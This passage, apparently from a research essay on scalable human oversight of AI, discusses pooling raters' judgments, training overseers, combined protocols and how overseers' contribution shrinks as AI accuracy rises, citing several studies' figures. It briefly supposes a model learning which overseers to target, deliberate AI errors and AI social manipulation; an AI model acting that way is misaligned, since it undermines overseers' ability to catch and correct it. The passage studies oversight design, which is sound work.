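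The evidence for pooling raters' judgments is stronger. In the fact-checking study, individual raters who saw the AI's evidence were right on 75.1% of the sentences where the AI had low confidence. Taking a majority vote of roughly five raters per sentence raised accuracy to 84.5%. Five independent raters of the same individual accuracy would reach about 90%, so the raters' errors overlapped somewhat. Pooling requires more raters, and it works poorly when most of them make the same mistake, which is likely if they all trust the same misleading AI verdict.

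Getting better overseers also seems worthwhile. Between the second and last rounds of that study, unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose by 6.8 points, slightly more than evidence had added earlier. Practice probably explains much of this gain, though the mix of people may also have changed. Designers could also select people by skill, which is easier to measure reliably than resolution.

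A single robust protocol could combine several of these measures. Overseers would record a verdict and confidence, see the AI's evidence without its conclusion, and then give a final rating. Software would correct and pool the ratings. Nobody has tested the combination, but its parts have more support than personalised protocols do. It would also avoid one security risk of matching, that a model could learn whom to target from rules that assign more deference to certain people.

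Matching makes more sense when the differences between people are large and easy to measure. A designer can see without a 400-item test that one reviewer never accepts the AI's corrections and another accepts all of them. Giving those two reviewers different protocols might be sensible if randomized trials showed that it helped. Small differences in M-ratio probably aren't worth acting on.

### What remains as AI accuracy pulls ahead

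Overseers can raise accuracy only on items where the AI is wrong and they are right. In Xu and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong on 31.1% of the test items, and people were right on about 29% of those, or 8.9% of all items. If a stronger AI were wrong on 5% of items and people still got 29% of those right, perfect routing would raise accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Matching the protocol to the overseer could add no more than that, and real routing would add less.

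People might also correctly answer a smaller share of the items a stronger AI gets wrong, since those items would probably be harder. If the AI became more accurate than Ben even where he is 95% sure, he would do best to defer on everything, and his self-knowledge would no longer improve the result. This is why Recchia and colleagues warn against relying on people to answer when they know and defer otherwise, a strategy that provides less oversight as the AI improves. They recommend comparing any new protocol with always accepting the model's answers.

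However, average accuracy may understate what overseers contribute. An AI that is right 99% of the time could still be dangerous if its few errors were deliberate or catastrophic, and an overseer who caught some of them would be valuable even if she barely changed the average. On the deception dataset where people noticed social manipulation, their majority vote was right 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%. That is a difference of only one item out of 60, but people and the AI seemed to notice different things. The AI's confidence was useless for routing those items, so a designer would have to use something else, such as the overseers' own confidence, if that proved more informative.

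Self-knowledge could also help overseers recognise when they can't judge an item. A designer could send such items to a specialist, or delay the AI's action until someone had checked it more thoroughly. This would make Ben's doubts useful even when his answers were no better than the AI's. The fact-checkers had an option for sentences they couldn't confidently assess, but the researchers asked them to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer. That is reasonable in a study of accuracy, but in real oversight the same rule would encourage people to guess.
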